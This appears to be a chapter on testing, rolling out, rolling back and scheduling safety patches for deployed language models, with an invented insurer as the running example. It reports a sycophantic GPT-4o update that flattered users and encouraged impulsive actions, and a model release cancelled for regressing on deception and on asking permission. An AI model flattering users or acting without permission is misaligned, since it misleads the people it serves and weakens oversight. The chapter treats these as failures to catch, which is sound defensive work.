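A team should decide what counts as a pass before it tests a patch, because after weeks of work it will be tempted to explain away a bad result. Chishti and colleagues propose release gates that compare the results in each category with a fixed limit. In their example of a programming assistant, more than 95% of the database code must pass its tests, all structured output must have the right format, and no code may fail the security checks. They admit that they chose the thresholds in their own trial by intuition, and how to set such limits well remains an open problem.

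Medical device makers have a more developed version of the idea. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many devices before they go on sale, and a significant change can require another application, which is awkward for software that its maker expects to keep improving. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a manufacturer describe future changes to a device's AI software in advance. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that once the agency has authorized the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each. Some changes outside the plan still require one.

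Vecchione lists the three parts of a plan in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan for AI-enabled device software*: the intended changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. No such rule applies to an insurer's claims assistant, but Larkfield could write a similar plan.

| Part of the plan | Larkfield's version |
|---|---|
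| Intended changes | Safety vectors up to a strength of 0.75, or brief retraining on refusals. A new base model or a new tool falls outside the plan and needs a full review |
| Method | The tests, number of prompts, judge and limits, all chosen before anyone makes the patch |
| Effects | What each change could damage, who would suffer, and what the company would do about it |

The limits in the second part might look like this:

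| Test | Prompts | Larkfield accepts the patch if |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 2,000 | Harmful compliance is below 6%, including the margin of error |
| Harmless requests that look harmful | 2,000 | Over-refusal is below 5%, including the margin of error |
| Claims questions | 1,000, paired | Accuracy falls by no more than two points, and a person has read every negative flip |
| Tool calls | 600 | Every call has a valid format |
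| Long conversations | 300, paired | The assistant gives way to unsupported objections no more often than before, and still accepts good evidence |
| Retest after tuning | The same harmful requests | No limit; the result goes into the record |

Including the margin of error makes the rule stricter. February's patch met the 6% limit with a measured 5%, but with 400 requests the true rate could have been 7%. With 2,000 requests the margin is about one point, so a measured 5% just passes. Even if all 600 tool calls in a test are valid, the true failure rate could still be about one in 200.

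The FDA comparison has weaknesses. The agency reviews a manufacturer's plan, while Larkfield would approve its own and could quietly loosen a limit when a patch was urgent. A manager outside the team that makes the patches should therefore approve any change to the limits. The law firm Knobbe also points out that the FDA's recommendations aren't legally binding. The agency is still working out how to regulate devices built on generative models, and in an August 2026 discussion paper it asked for views on how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

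The plan should also cover what happens after a failure. If a company runs six independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a good patch has a 26% chance of failing at least one. A single retest with new prompts is reasonable, but the company shouldn't keep testing until the patch passes. A bad patch with a 20% chance of passing each attempt by luck has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

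## Releasing a patch in stages and rolling it back

A patch that has passed its tests can still fail with real users, who ask things the testers never thought of. A staged release limits the damage. The company tries the patch on a small share of its traffic, increases the share if nothing goes wrong, and keeps the earlier version ready in case it has to roll the patch back.

### From copied traffic to everyone

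The first and safest stage is a shadow run. The company sends a copy of each live message to the patched model and records the answer, while users see only the current model's replies. Staff can then read the cases where one version refused and the other didn't. In a case study of AI systems that control robots and similar machines, *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) found that shadow runs revealed regressions that isolated tests had missed, including an average of 17 additional departures from policy per run.

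A shadow run tests only one reply at a time, because the user's next message responds to the current model's reply, not the patched model's. The company also has to block the shadow copy's tool calls, or the copy might open a second claim for the same burglary.

The next stage is a canary release, which Google's *Canarying Releases* defines as a partial, time-limited release that engineers evaluate before going further. For changes to prompts, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests 5% to 10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. Larkfield, the invented insurer, should assign whole conversations to one version so that the model doesn't change halfway through a policyholder's claim.

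Engineers should compare canary users with users of the current version over the same period. If Larkfield instead compared this week with last week, a storm in between could change users' questions enough to hide a fault or suggest one that didn't exist. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that researchers have given little formal attention to canary releases of models whose incoming data is changing.

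If the canary goes well, the company widens the release, perhaps to a quarter of users and then to everyone, waiting at each stage. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends setting a stop condition beforehand and giving someone the authority to stop the release. Nobody should adjust the patch during the canary, because the adjusted version wouldn't have passed the tests.

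### How long it takes to see a rare failure

Google gives an example of a faulty release that fails 20% of requests. If only 5% of traffic goes to it, the overall error rate is 20% × 5% = 1%. Far fewer users see errors, but engineers could easily overlook a 1-point rise in the overall rate, so they need to count errors separately for each version.

Rare failures are much harder to find. The 3/*n* rule for test prompts also applies to live traffic, so a company needs about 3/0.0001 = 30,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a failure that occurs once in 10,000. Suppose Larkfield receives 10,000 messages a day:

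| Stage | Messages to the patched model per day | Time to reach 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow run on all traffic | 10,000 | 3 days |
| 5% canary | 500 | 60 days |
| 25% of users | 2,500 | 12 days |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 3 days |

A canary that receives 5% of traffic for one day would have only a 5% chance of including such a failure. Using 10% of traffic for two days would raise that chance to only 18%. The company must also detect the failure when it occurs, so if its judge model catches 90% of failures, the company needs about 33,300 requests instead of 30,000.

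A smaller company with 200 messages a day would need 150 days to reach 30,000 messages, even with all its traffic on the patched model, and would probably have tuned the model again by then. It would learn more by testing for the most serious failures than by waiting for them to happen. A provider that installs one shared patch on 300 models, each with 100 messages a day, would reach 30,000 in one day, but the combined count could be used to detect only failures that the models have in common.

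Canaries are much better at detecting over-refusal than harmful compliance, because few messages are harmful. If 20 of Larkfield's 10,000 daily messages are harmful, a canary that receives 5% of traffic gets about one of them a day. Distinguishing a harmful compliance rate of 5% from one of 15% takes about 140 harmful requests per version, which would take the canary 140 days. A rise in wrongly refused messages from 0.5% to 2% would be detectable after about 860 messages, in less than two days.

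The navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of the incidents on its services, according to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*. That is a substantial benefit, but preventing most incidents still requires other safeguards.

### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software for business computers and frequently sends files of detection rules to the program installed on each computer. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it released a rules file that crashed Windows computers, and it withdrew the file 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

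The definition for this type of rule listed 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), nobody had noticed because all 12 fixed cases in the automated tests accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never had to read it. Four earlier releases of rules of this type had also worked. One of the July rules required a particular value for the 21st input, so the sensor tried to read a value that wasn't there, and Windows crashed. The program that checked rules before release had approved the file because it also expected 21 inputs.

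CrowdStrike already released the sensor itself in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It did not stage the rules files, which contained settings rather than code. Staging them would very probably have limited this failure, because affected computers crashed the next time Windows sent the relevant kind of notification. With a first group of 1%, most of the other 99% would never have received the file.

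Withdrawing the file protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but customers and partners had to restore the ones that had crashed. Many were running again within hours, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). By 29 July, ten days after the release, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update. CrowdStrike now releases rules to successively larger groups, waits after each group, and lets customers choose when and where to install them.

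A company can usually withdraw a bad model patch more easily than CrowdStrike could withdraw its update, because the model runs on servers that can load the earlier version even if the new one produces nonsense. A model on customers' phones is closer to CrowdStrike's situation. However, faults in a model are harder to notice. A canary release would quickly reveal a patch that broke every tool call, but it could miss one that made an assistant slightly too generous, because the answers would still be polite and plausible.

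### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o on a small group of users in April 2025, and the trial made the update look better than it was. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the decision to release a GPT-4o update that proved sycophantic. The update did well on the standard tests, and users in the trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes favoured agreeable answers. The trial also used those ratings, so it partly measured what the training had rewarded.

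OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI had to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version back before paying users did, according to a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

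Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy to its release tests and said that problems such as deception or a bad personality could block a release even when the measurements looked good. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates and promised to announce even small changes. The new approach seems to have had some effect. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had regressed on deception and on asking permission before acting (Pearl, 2026, *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*).

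Larkfield could easily repeat OpenAI's mistake. Policyholders would probably give high ratings to an assistant that approved too many goodwill payments, so a canary release judged only by customer satisfaction would pass. The company should also compare the average payment in the two groups.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, that Anthropic reversed or repaired in spring 2026. A lower default level of reasoning lasted 34 days, a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning lasted 15 days, and an instruction to write shorter answers lasted four days.

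The instruction limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no regression, but a broader set of tests later found a 3% drop on one evaluation. A company might not think of such a small edit as a release and so might not stage it, just as CrowdStrike did not stage its rules files.

The three changes also reached different groups of users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general decline. Google recommends running only one canary at a time, partly because overlapping trials make it hard to tell which change caused a problem. Larkfield should therefore avoid releasing a safety patch in the same week as a new system prompt. For changes that might make the model less capable, Anthropic promised gradual releases, broader tests and a waiting period.

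### What each kind of patch requires

To roll back a patch, the company needs the right file and a server that can run it.

| Patch | How to undo it | What the company must have kept |
|---|---|---|
| Change merged into the weights | Load the earlier checkpoint | The complete checkpoint |
| Separate LoRA adapter | Unload it | The earlier adapter, if the patch replaced one |
| Learned prefix | Delete it from the input | The earlier prefix, if the patch replaced one |
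| Written instruction | Restore the old system prompt | The old text |
| Classifier | Switch it off or restore its predecessor | The earlier version and its threshold |
| Further training by a provider | Send requests to the earlier tuned version | A version that the provider still runs |

A checkpoint of a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 GB at two bytes per weight, so it costs little to store. Subtracting a safety vector after merging it is a poor substitute for a saved copy, because computers round each weight to a limited number of digits and the subtraction may not restore the exact original. Safe LoRA discards part of the customer's update, and the engineer cannot recover that part from the patched model.

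The model may also depend on other components that changed with it. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends rolling back the whole configuration together. For Larkfield, that includes the base model, adapter, system prompt, classifier threshold, tool definitions and any search index of policy documents. If the patch came with a new tool format, the old model restored on its own might send calls that the claims software no longer accepts.

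The company should roll back to an exact version number, because restoring a provider's alias may not restore the old weights (tianpan.co, *Model Rollback Velocity*, 2026).

Keeping the old version running alongside the patched one makes rollback fast. The system in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) never alters a released guardrail. It runs several versions side by side, and a rollback only redirects requests to an older one. Doing this with whole models takes much more memory because each version needs a full copy, but two LoRA adapters can share the same base model.

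### Conversations, prompts and payments that remain

A rollback changes the model but leaves its past answers in saved conversations. A restored model may keep refusing because the patched model's refusals are still in the conversation. Conversely, when a patch goes live, the patched model may be more likely to finish a false invoice that the old model had half written than to start a new one.

Larkfield should therefore replay some saved conversations through both versions before a release and again after a rollback. The Claude Code bug shows why these tests should include old conversations. It affected only sessions idle for over an hour, and in those sessions it discarded earlier reasoning at every turn instead of once. Anthropic did not catch it in code reviews, automated tests or internal use. If a conversation concerns a sensitive claim, the simplest remedy may be to start a new one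 with a short factual summary.

People also adapt their prompts to a patched model. Suppose the patch made the assistant too cautious about burglary claims, and an engineer added the instruction "Answer questions about crimes fully". After a rollback, the earlier, less cautious model would receive that instruction and might be less safe than it was before the patch. The company should store each system prompt with the model version it was written for and restore the two together. It should also warn employees who have written their own prompts.

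Rollback doesn't reverse actions in the outside world, either. If the patched assistant has approved 200 excessive payments, Larkfield has to decide separately whether to honour them. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* recommends planning compensating actions in advance for any system whose tools have serious consequences.

### When rollback reopens the gap

Rolling back a safety patch brings back the fault it fixed, and more people may now know about that fault. CISA, FBI and ACSC's *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), a guide from American and Australian government agencies, warns that attackers study software patches to find the flaws the patches fix. Attackers can't inspect a hosted model's weights, but release notes or a new refusal could show them which requests used to work.

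Whether to roll back depends on how many people each fault affects and how badly. Suppose a new patch lowers harmful compliance from 15% to 5% but wrongly refuses 4% of honest messages. With 20 harmful messages among 10,000 a day, a rollback would spare about 400 honest policyholders a wrong refusal each day and let through about two more harmful answers. If each wrong refusal costs Larkfield $5 in staff time, the rollback saves money only when a harmful answer costs less than about $1,000 on average, and one false repair invoice could easily cost more than that.

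If the patch is adjustable, the company can lower the repair strength instead. For a separate adapter, the company runs the model with *W* + *sBA* and reduces *s*. In Larkfield's February tests, lowering the strength from 0.75 to 0.5 reduced over-refusal from 9% to 4% and raised harmful compliance only from 4% to 5%. Larkfield could make that change immediately because it had already tested both strengths. An untested strength is effectively a new patch and should go through the tests before release.

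A temporary filter can deal with a fault during a rollback, or when every available version shares the fault. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example of a shared fault, in which training for one personality unintentionally rewarded metaphors about goblins and other creatures. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to the prompt of Codex, its programming tool. Larkfield's January and May assistants also share a fault, the false-invoice flaw, so rolling back from May to January would not fix it.

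Filters often have to start broad. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. In August a retrained classifier cut those diversions by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Larkfield could likewise send blocked messages to its claims staff instead of refusing them. It should tell policyholders when this happens so they can report false alarms.

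Suspending a model is the last resort. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone on 12 June 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. The US government had ordered Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals, and the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time. The model returned on 1 July with a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Because a legal order forced the suspension, the case doesn't show when a company should choose to suspend a model. Anthropic found that weaker models could do what the technique got Fable 5 to do, which suggests that the technique alone would not have justified a suspension.

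Anthropic has since proposed judging such bypasses by how much ability they give an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work for, how little effort they take and how easily others can find them. Larkfield could use similar criteria for its own faults, with triggers like these:

| Response | Sign that should trigger it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full rollback | More than 1% of tool calls are invalid, or answers get worse across several kinds of claim | The old fault returns, so a filter should be in place first |
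| Lower repair strength | Wrong refusals double, but other answers are normal | The fault returns in part |
| Temporary filter | One clearly recognizable kind of harmful request gets through | The filter also stops some honest requests |
| Suspension | Serious harm is continuing, and neither the old version nor a filter would stop it | Claims staff must handle every message |

The thresholds should be written down before the release, along with the name of someone who can act on them outside office hours. OpenAI, for example, recognized its GPT-4o problem on a Sunday. CISA, the FBI and the ACSC also recommend practising for incidents. For Larkfield, this should include timing a rollback of the whole configuration and then checking that the old assistant still works.

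## How long customers take to install patches

A patch protects only the customers who install it. Studies of millions of computers and phones have found that users usually take weeks or months to install patches, and some never do. Nobody appears to have published similar measurements for language models, but the causes of delay in other software suggest which customers will be slowest.

### Half-lives and stragglers

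Suppose a provider releases a safety patch to 1,000 customers, and every 30 days half of those who still lack it install it. The share still exposed after *t* days is

*S*(*t*) = (1/2)^(*t*/30).

Suppose 1,000 customers need a patch, and every 30 days half of those still without it install it. After 30 days 500 customers are still exposed, after 60 days 250, and after 90 days 125. The patch takes about 100 days to reach 90% of customers and about 200 to reach 99%. Total exposure is 1,000 × 30/ln 2, or about 43,000 customer-days. If half installed it every 15 days instead, total exposure would halve and about 16 customers would still be exposed after 90 days.

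Some early studies of internet servers found curves like this. Nappa, Johnson and colleagues report in *The Attack of the Clones* that one study estimated a half-life of 6.3 days for a 2002 flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and another found 20 to 30 days for flaws in general. But the OpenSSL patching came in two bursts, first when the flaw became public and again after a worm began to exploit it, and each burst was almost over within a month.

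A single half-life also leaves out customers who never patch. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 customers patch with a half-life of 20 days and the other 200 never patch.

| Days after release | Exposed, if half of the rest install every 30 days | Exposed, if 200 never install |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 500 | 483 |
| 60 | 250 | 300 |
| 90 | 125 | 235 |
| 180 | 16 | 202 |

After a month, the two groups look alike. A provider that stopped counting at that point might expect 16 customers to be exposed after six months, when the actual number would be 202.

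Ordinary programs behave more like the second group. Nappa and colleagues followed 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten Windows programs on 8.4 million computers whose owners shared data with Symantec, a security company. The vulnerabilities became public between 2008 and 2012. The table gives the median number of days a fix took to reach 50% and 90% of the vulnerable computers. The percentages show the share of each program's fixes that reached each level before the study ended.

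| Program | Half | 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 15 days (100%) | 246 days (93%) |
| Firefox | 36 days (91%) | 179 days (39%) |
| Word | 79 days (100%) | 799 days (50%) |
| Adobe Reader | 188 days (90%) | 219 days (13%) |
| Adobe Flash | 247 days (59%) | 689 days (5%) |

Chrome's fixes took 15 days to reach half of computers and 246 days to reach 90%. If the number of unpatched computers had kept halving every 15 days, the fixes would have reached 90% in 50 days. Firefox's time to 90% is shorter than Chrome's only because it leaves out the 61% of Firefox fixes that never reached 90%.

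An earlier study found that 97% of active copies of Chrome updated within 21 days. Nappa and colleagues attribute most of the difference between that result and their own to copies that people had installed but rarely opened. A company could easily have a customized model that is rarely used, such as one behind an internal tool that a few people open twice a year.

In the median case, the fix for a flaw had reached at most 14% of vulnerable computers by the time a working attack became public. Another 80 flaws were in code that two programs shared. The fixes for the two programs came out a median of 11 days apart, and 118 days apart in one case. Attackers can use the first fix to work out what to try on the other program, and they could use a visible correction to a base model in the same way against its customized versions.

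### Exploited flaws in large organizations

These figures are old, and automatic updating has spread since, but large organizations are still slow. The American agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, which organizations have the most reason to fix. According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, organizations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. Verizon's figures cover more than 13,000 organizations, as CyberScoop reported, and the median number of catalogued flaws each had to fix rose from 11 to 16.

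Qualys, a security company, supplied Verizon with more than a billion repair records. Abbasi (2026) of Qualys counts each occurrence of a flaw separately in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35% of occurrences were still open, compared with 27% a year earlier, and 9% had no prospect of repair soon. The median time from detection to repair was 9 days. Verizon's figure is 43 days, probably because Verizon counts until an organization has fixed a flaw everywhere, so a few neglected machines can add weeks.

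Organizations repaired more flaws in 2025 than ever before, but the number of occurrences grew by 78%. Even the best fix only 30% to 40% of them in the first week, according to Verizon's report, as quoted by runZero. Abbasi takes this as evidence of a limit on any process that depends on people to sort the flaws, approve the changes and wait for an agreed time to make them. Qualys sells automated repair, so it has an interest in that conclusion, and in its own data, organizations got faster in 2023 and 2024. It is easier to believe that a larger workload slows repairs. Larkfield, the invented insurer, has one assistant to patch, but a bank with forty customized models would have to run forty sets of tests for every correction.

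### Fixes that arrive through a library

A customized model depends on its base model much as a program depends on a library. When the library's publisher fixes a flaw, the program stays vulnerable until its developers adopt the new version and rebuild. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) timed 1,677 such adoptions in 742 Java projects. Some projects used Dependabot, a bot on the code-sharing site GitHub that prepares updates for developers to accept. It can do this either for known vulnerabilities alone (security updates) or for every new release (version updates).

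| Dependabot setting when the project adopted the fix | Adoptions | Median delay after release | More than 90 days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 993 | 110.6 days | 52.9% |
| Security updates | 542 | 73.2 days | 46.9% |
| Version updates | 142 | 10.4 days | 31.0% |

The bot may not account for all of the difference, since developers who set up version updates are probably more careful in other ways too. The true delays are also probably longer than those measured. Hasan and colleagues identified 44,450 cases in which a project depended on a vulnerable library, but they could time only the 3.8% with a usable adoption date, which excludes projects that never updated. In a larger sample of 46,536 cases where a fix was already available, *Tracing Vulnerabilities in Maven* (2025) found a median delay of 151 days.

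Most of the delay came before anyone proposed the update. In the two most common patterns, a request to update appeared a median of 105 and 57.5 days after the flaw entered the US government's vulnerability database, and developers then adopted the fix within a median of 0 and 6 days, respectively. Only 12 of the 171 requests that Hasan and colleagues read mentioned the vulnerability, so most projects got the security fix by accident, as part of routine upkeep. Consistent with this, *Mining for Lags in Updating Critical Security Threats* (2025) found that projects that published new versions more often tended to be quicker to fix Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a Java logging library.

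### Android, where makers change the system first

Android is a closer parallel to customized models, because other companies modify the system before it reaches users. Google publishes security fixes every month. A phone maker such as Samsung adds them to its own version of Android and tests the result, and a mobile carrier may then test it again.

Jones, Yen and colleagues, in *Deploying Android Security Updates*, collected 1,953 update announcements from the four largest American carriers between 2015 and 2019, covering 274 phone and tablet models. Makers and carriers took a median of 24 days to release an update after Google published the fixes. Records from a social network's app showed that phones took another 11 days to install it, partly because carriers released updates in stages. Release times varied with the business relationship between maker and carrier. Updates for Motorola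 phones took a median of 10 days on T-Mobile and 37 on AT&T. The severity of the flaws made no clear difference. The average model received about a third of the monthly updates.

The 24-day figure describes only the best-supported phones. *50 Shades of Support* (Acar, Tuncay and colleagues, 2024) covers 367,000 official updates for 599 devices from four makers. Updates took 24 days to reach devices on monthly support, 41 or 63 days to reach those on less frequent schedules, such as quarterly or twice-yearly support, and up to 300 days to reach some supported devices. The delays are partly due to workload, since Samsung has to prepare and test about 20,000 variants of each update to cover all its combinations of model, country and carrier.

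Many fixes begin even earlier, in Linux, the system on which Android is built. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) traced fixes for Linux flaws that they had shown to be exploitable on Android. The fixes took a median of 21.5 days to reach Google's branches of the Android kernel, counting only the branches that had received them. Including the branches still waiting raised the median to at least 71.4 days. In the eight cases where a fix reached Google's Pixel phones during the study, it took a median of 181 days. That is a small sample, but Google makes both Android and the Pixel, so outside manufacturers can't be the only cause of delays.

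Like a phone maker, Larkfield has to test the developer's correction together with its own fine-tuning before policyholders receive it. Its task is harder in one respect, because it may have to train a new adapter, while a phone maker can usually merge a fix into its existing code. But Larkfield has one assistant to test instead of 20,000 variants, and because the model runs on a server, every policyholder gets the new version as soon as Larkfield switches to it.

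### Why customers wait

In a 2017 survey by Mirhosseini and Parnin, developers' main concerns about updates were changes that break their programs, difficulty understanding what an update would do, and the effort of moving to it. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) summarizes that survey and other research, including a study in which many developers didn't know about security warnings or were reluctant to act on them. All three concerns from the survey also apply to models, where it is even harder to understand what an update would do because nobody can read a change to the weights.

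The fear of breakage is reasonable, because some security fixes introduce new errors, as Li and Paxson found, and developers sometimes go back to an older version after a bad release. This may be why developers don't rush security updates even when a bot has prepared them. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (2022) found that projects accepted 74.5% of Dependabot's security updates but took longer over them than over routine updates, which they typically accepted within about four hours.

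Some customers delay on purpose because an update may be an attack. In March 2026, attackers used a stolen account to publish versions of axios, a popular JavaScript library, that installed a program for controlling the victim's computer. Dependabot has a "cooldown" setting that holds back new releases for a set time so that others can find such problems first. Tanaka and colleagues found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects had tried the setting. Most chose seven days, and security was a motive in 83 of the 92 cases where the motive was known. A company that downloads safety adapters from a public site has the same reason to wait a few days, since the quick checks for a mismatched adapter don't detect a malicious one.

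Customers may miss a patch because they don't know they have the software it fixes. Half of the computers that Nappa and colleagues studied had two copies of Flash, one in the browser and one inside another Adobe product. An owner who updated the first copy would naturally believe that Flash was fully patched. Similarly, a company may lose track of a customized model after its builder leaves, or miss a retirement warning because it went to someone in purchasing. Approvals add further delay, as when carriers test Android updates. It is uncertain how much each cause contributes, but the Java projects suggest that failing to start is a bigger problem than slow testing.

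None of this research surveyed people who run customized models. They may have reasons for delay that software developers seldom have. For example, customers who have deleted their training data, or who depend on a service that no longer accepts training jobs, couldn't install a corrected base model promptly.

### What is known about models

No published study appears to show how long applications stay on old model versions. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and AWS could calculate it from their own records, because they know which version answers each request. There also seem to be no figures on how often people who share fine-tuned models on Hugging Face rebuild them after the base model changes. Researchers could estimate this from public data, since many model cards name the parent model and the site records upload dates. The estimate would be rough because uploaders may publish a rebuilt model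 as a separate entry, and the cards don't always identify the exact base version.

Evidence about forced retirements is anecdotal. For example, some Google customers posted on forums that they couldn't find a suitable successor to their tuned Gemini 2.5 models. People who migrate without difficulty rarely post about it, so these posts show what delays customers but not how many are late.

Retirement puts an upper limit on the lag for hosted models. If the provider in the example shut down the old version after 90 days, the last 125 customers would no longer be exposed to the flaw, but those with a customized version would have no working model. Companies that run their own copies have no such limit, so they probably have the longest lags. Larkfield, which took from August to November to move to a base model without the false-invoice flaw, would be among the slowest eighth in the example.

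### Ways to shorten the lag

Automatic updates have the best evidence behind them. In the study by Nappa and colleagues, versions that updated silently reached half of the vulnerable computers in 27 days, compared with 41 days for versions that users updated by hand. They also cite research on Windows, where the share of users with every patch rose from under 5% to 90% after Microsoft turned on automatic updates by default. Expertise helps too. Patches reached half of security analysts' vulnerable computers in 18 days, compared with 45 days for users in general, although the study identified only 369 analysts.

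A provider can't just swap the base model under a customer's adapter, because the adapter may stop working properly. But it could prepare the update, as Dependabot does. With the customer's permission, it would retrain the adapter on the corrected base, run the customer's tests and ask for approval. The Java data suggests this would remove the longest part of the wait. Projects adopted fixes a median of 9 days after release when a bot opened the pull request and 89 days when a developer did.

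Notices help less, even with the fix attached. Projects that used Dependabot's security updates, which work this way, were still a median of 73 days late. Mirhosseini and Parnin found that projects with automated pull requests updated 1.6 times as often as those without, but accepted only about a third of the requests. A notice about a model should at least name the affected base versions and include a test request, so that the customer can check its own version the same day.

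The case for deadlines is weaker. Abbasi reports that three years of new tools and official mandates have not overcome the limit on repair speed, although other things also changed, especially the number of flaws. A retirement date is a deadline customers can't ignore, but it makes them replace the whole model when they may need only one correction. It also doesn't help customers whose provider offers no suitable successor.

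Separating safety fixes from other changes gives the customer less to test. Google's Project Treble separated the core of Android from device-specific code, and Jones and colleagues found that Treble phones got security updates 7 days sooner on average, though they still waited 19 days. Treble phones were also newer, which may explain some of the difference. In the Log4Shell case, developers made over half of the fixes by moving to a patch-level release, the smallest kind of version change. A model developer could likewise publish its August correction as a small adapter for the January base model, instead of including it only in a new version with different skills and a different tone. Customers would still have to test the adapter together with their own adapters.

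Patches take effect soonest when customers don't have to install them. Through Project Mainline, Google sends fixes for 25 parts of Android directly to phones, without waiting for phone makers or carriers. A company that hosts models can put a classifier in front of all of them, or add a shared patch to every customized version. When Claude Fable 5 returned in July, all its users got the new classifier at once, along with the extra false alarms it caused.

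Customers have good reasons to object to changes they don't know about. A silent change makes their test results out of date, and if the model starts to behave differently, they may spend days looking for the fault in their own software. Even if the new model's average score is better, it can fail on inputs the old one handled correctly (negative flips). CrowdStrike's faulty rules file crashed computers even at companies that had chosen to run an older version of the program.

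These objections apply most strongly to changes in the weights, which can affect any answer. For those, a provider should offer both the old and new versions for a limited time so that customers can run tests before they switch. A filter for one serious flaw affects fewer requests and is easy to remove, so a provider can reasonably install it before customers test it, provided it tells them the same day. If Larkfield's provider began blocking suspicious repair invoices, the company would need to know at once, because honest policyholders whose invoices for burst pipes were blocked would start calling its claims staff.

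## Setting a patch schedule

Installing a patch straight away risks introducing an undiscovered fault in the patch, but waiting leaves the old fault open for longer. Oracle (2026) has received reports of successful attacks on customers who had not applied available patches. A patch schedule sets in advance how long to wait, how often to patch, and which faults justify breaking the routine.

### How long to wait for one patch

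The best-known attempt to calculate the wait is by Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*. As a patch ages without complaints, the chance *F*(*t*) that it has an undiscovered fault goes down. Meanwhile the chance *A*(*t*) that an attacker uses the unpatched hole goes up. They advise installing the patch on the first day *t* when

*F*(*t*) × cost of a bad patch + cost of installing ≤ *A*(*t*) × cost of a break-in.

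To estimate *F*, Beattie and colleagues looked up 136 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities from 1999 to 2001. Of these, 112 had a patch to judge, and the publishers later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches (18%). Half of the faults were found within 17.5 days, but the average was 64 days and the slowest to be found took 500. The curve of problems resolved over time bent at about 10 and 30 days, so they recommended patching at one of those points.

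That advice uses only half of the model, because the researchers had no usable figures for *A*, which depends on the site, and left each administrator to estimate it. They also admit that the bends could be due to chance, since the sample had so few faulty patches. In a later summary, Shostack, one of the researchers, said that about one patch in six was replaced, mostly within 30 days, and added that they had not examined how severe the faults were.

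A simpler version shows what the answer depends on. Suppose each day without the patch costs a company *h* on average, and a bad patch costs *B*. On the day of release the patch has a 5% chance of being bad, about the share of security fixes that introduced a new error in Li and Paxson's study. Other users find and report faults, so this chance halves every 10 days. The expected cost of waiting *t* days is then

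*C*(*t*) = *ht* + 0.05 × *B* × (1/2)^(*t*/10).

| Days waited | Total cost if *B* = 1,000*h* | Total cost if *B* = 200*h* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50*h* | 10*h* |
| 10 | 35*h* | 15*h* |
| 18 | 32*h* | 21*h* |
| 30 | 36*h* | 31*h* |
| 60 | 61*h* | 60*h* |

If a bad patch does as much harm as 1,000 days of exposure, the best wait is about 18 days. The company should wait only if the harm exceeds about 290 days of exposure, so if it equals 200, the company should install the patch at once. Above 290 days, each doubling of the daily risk, *h*, shortens the best wait by 10 days, so a company whose daily risk doubled would wait 8 days instead of 18.

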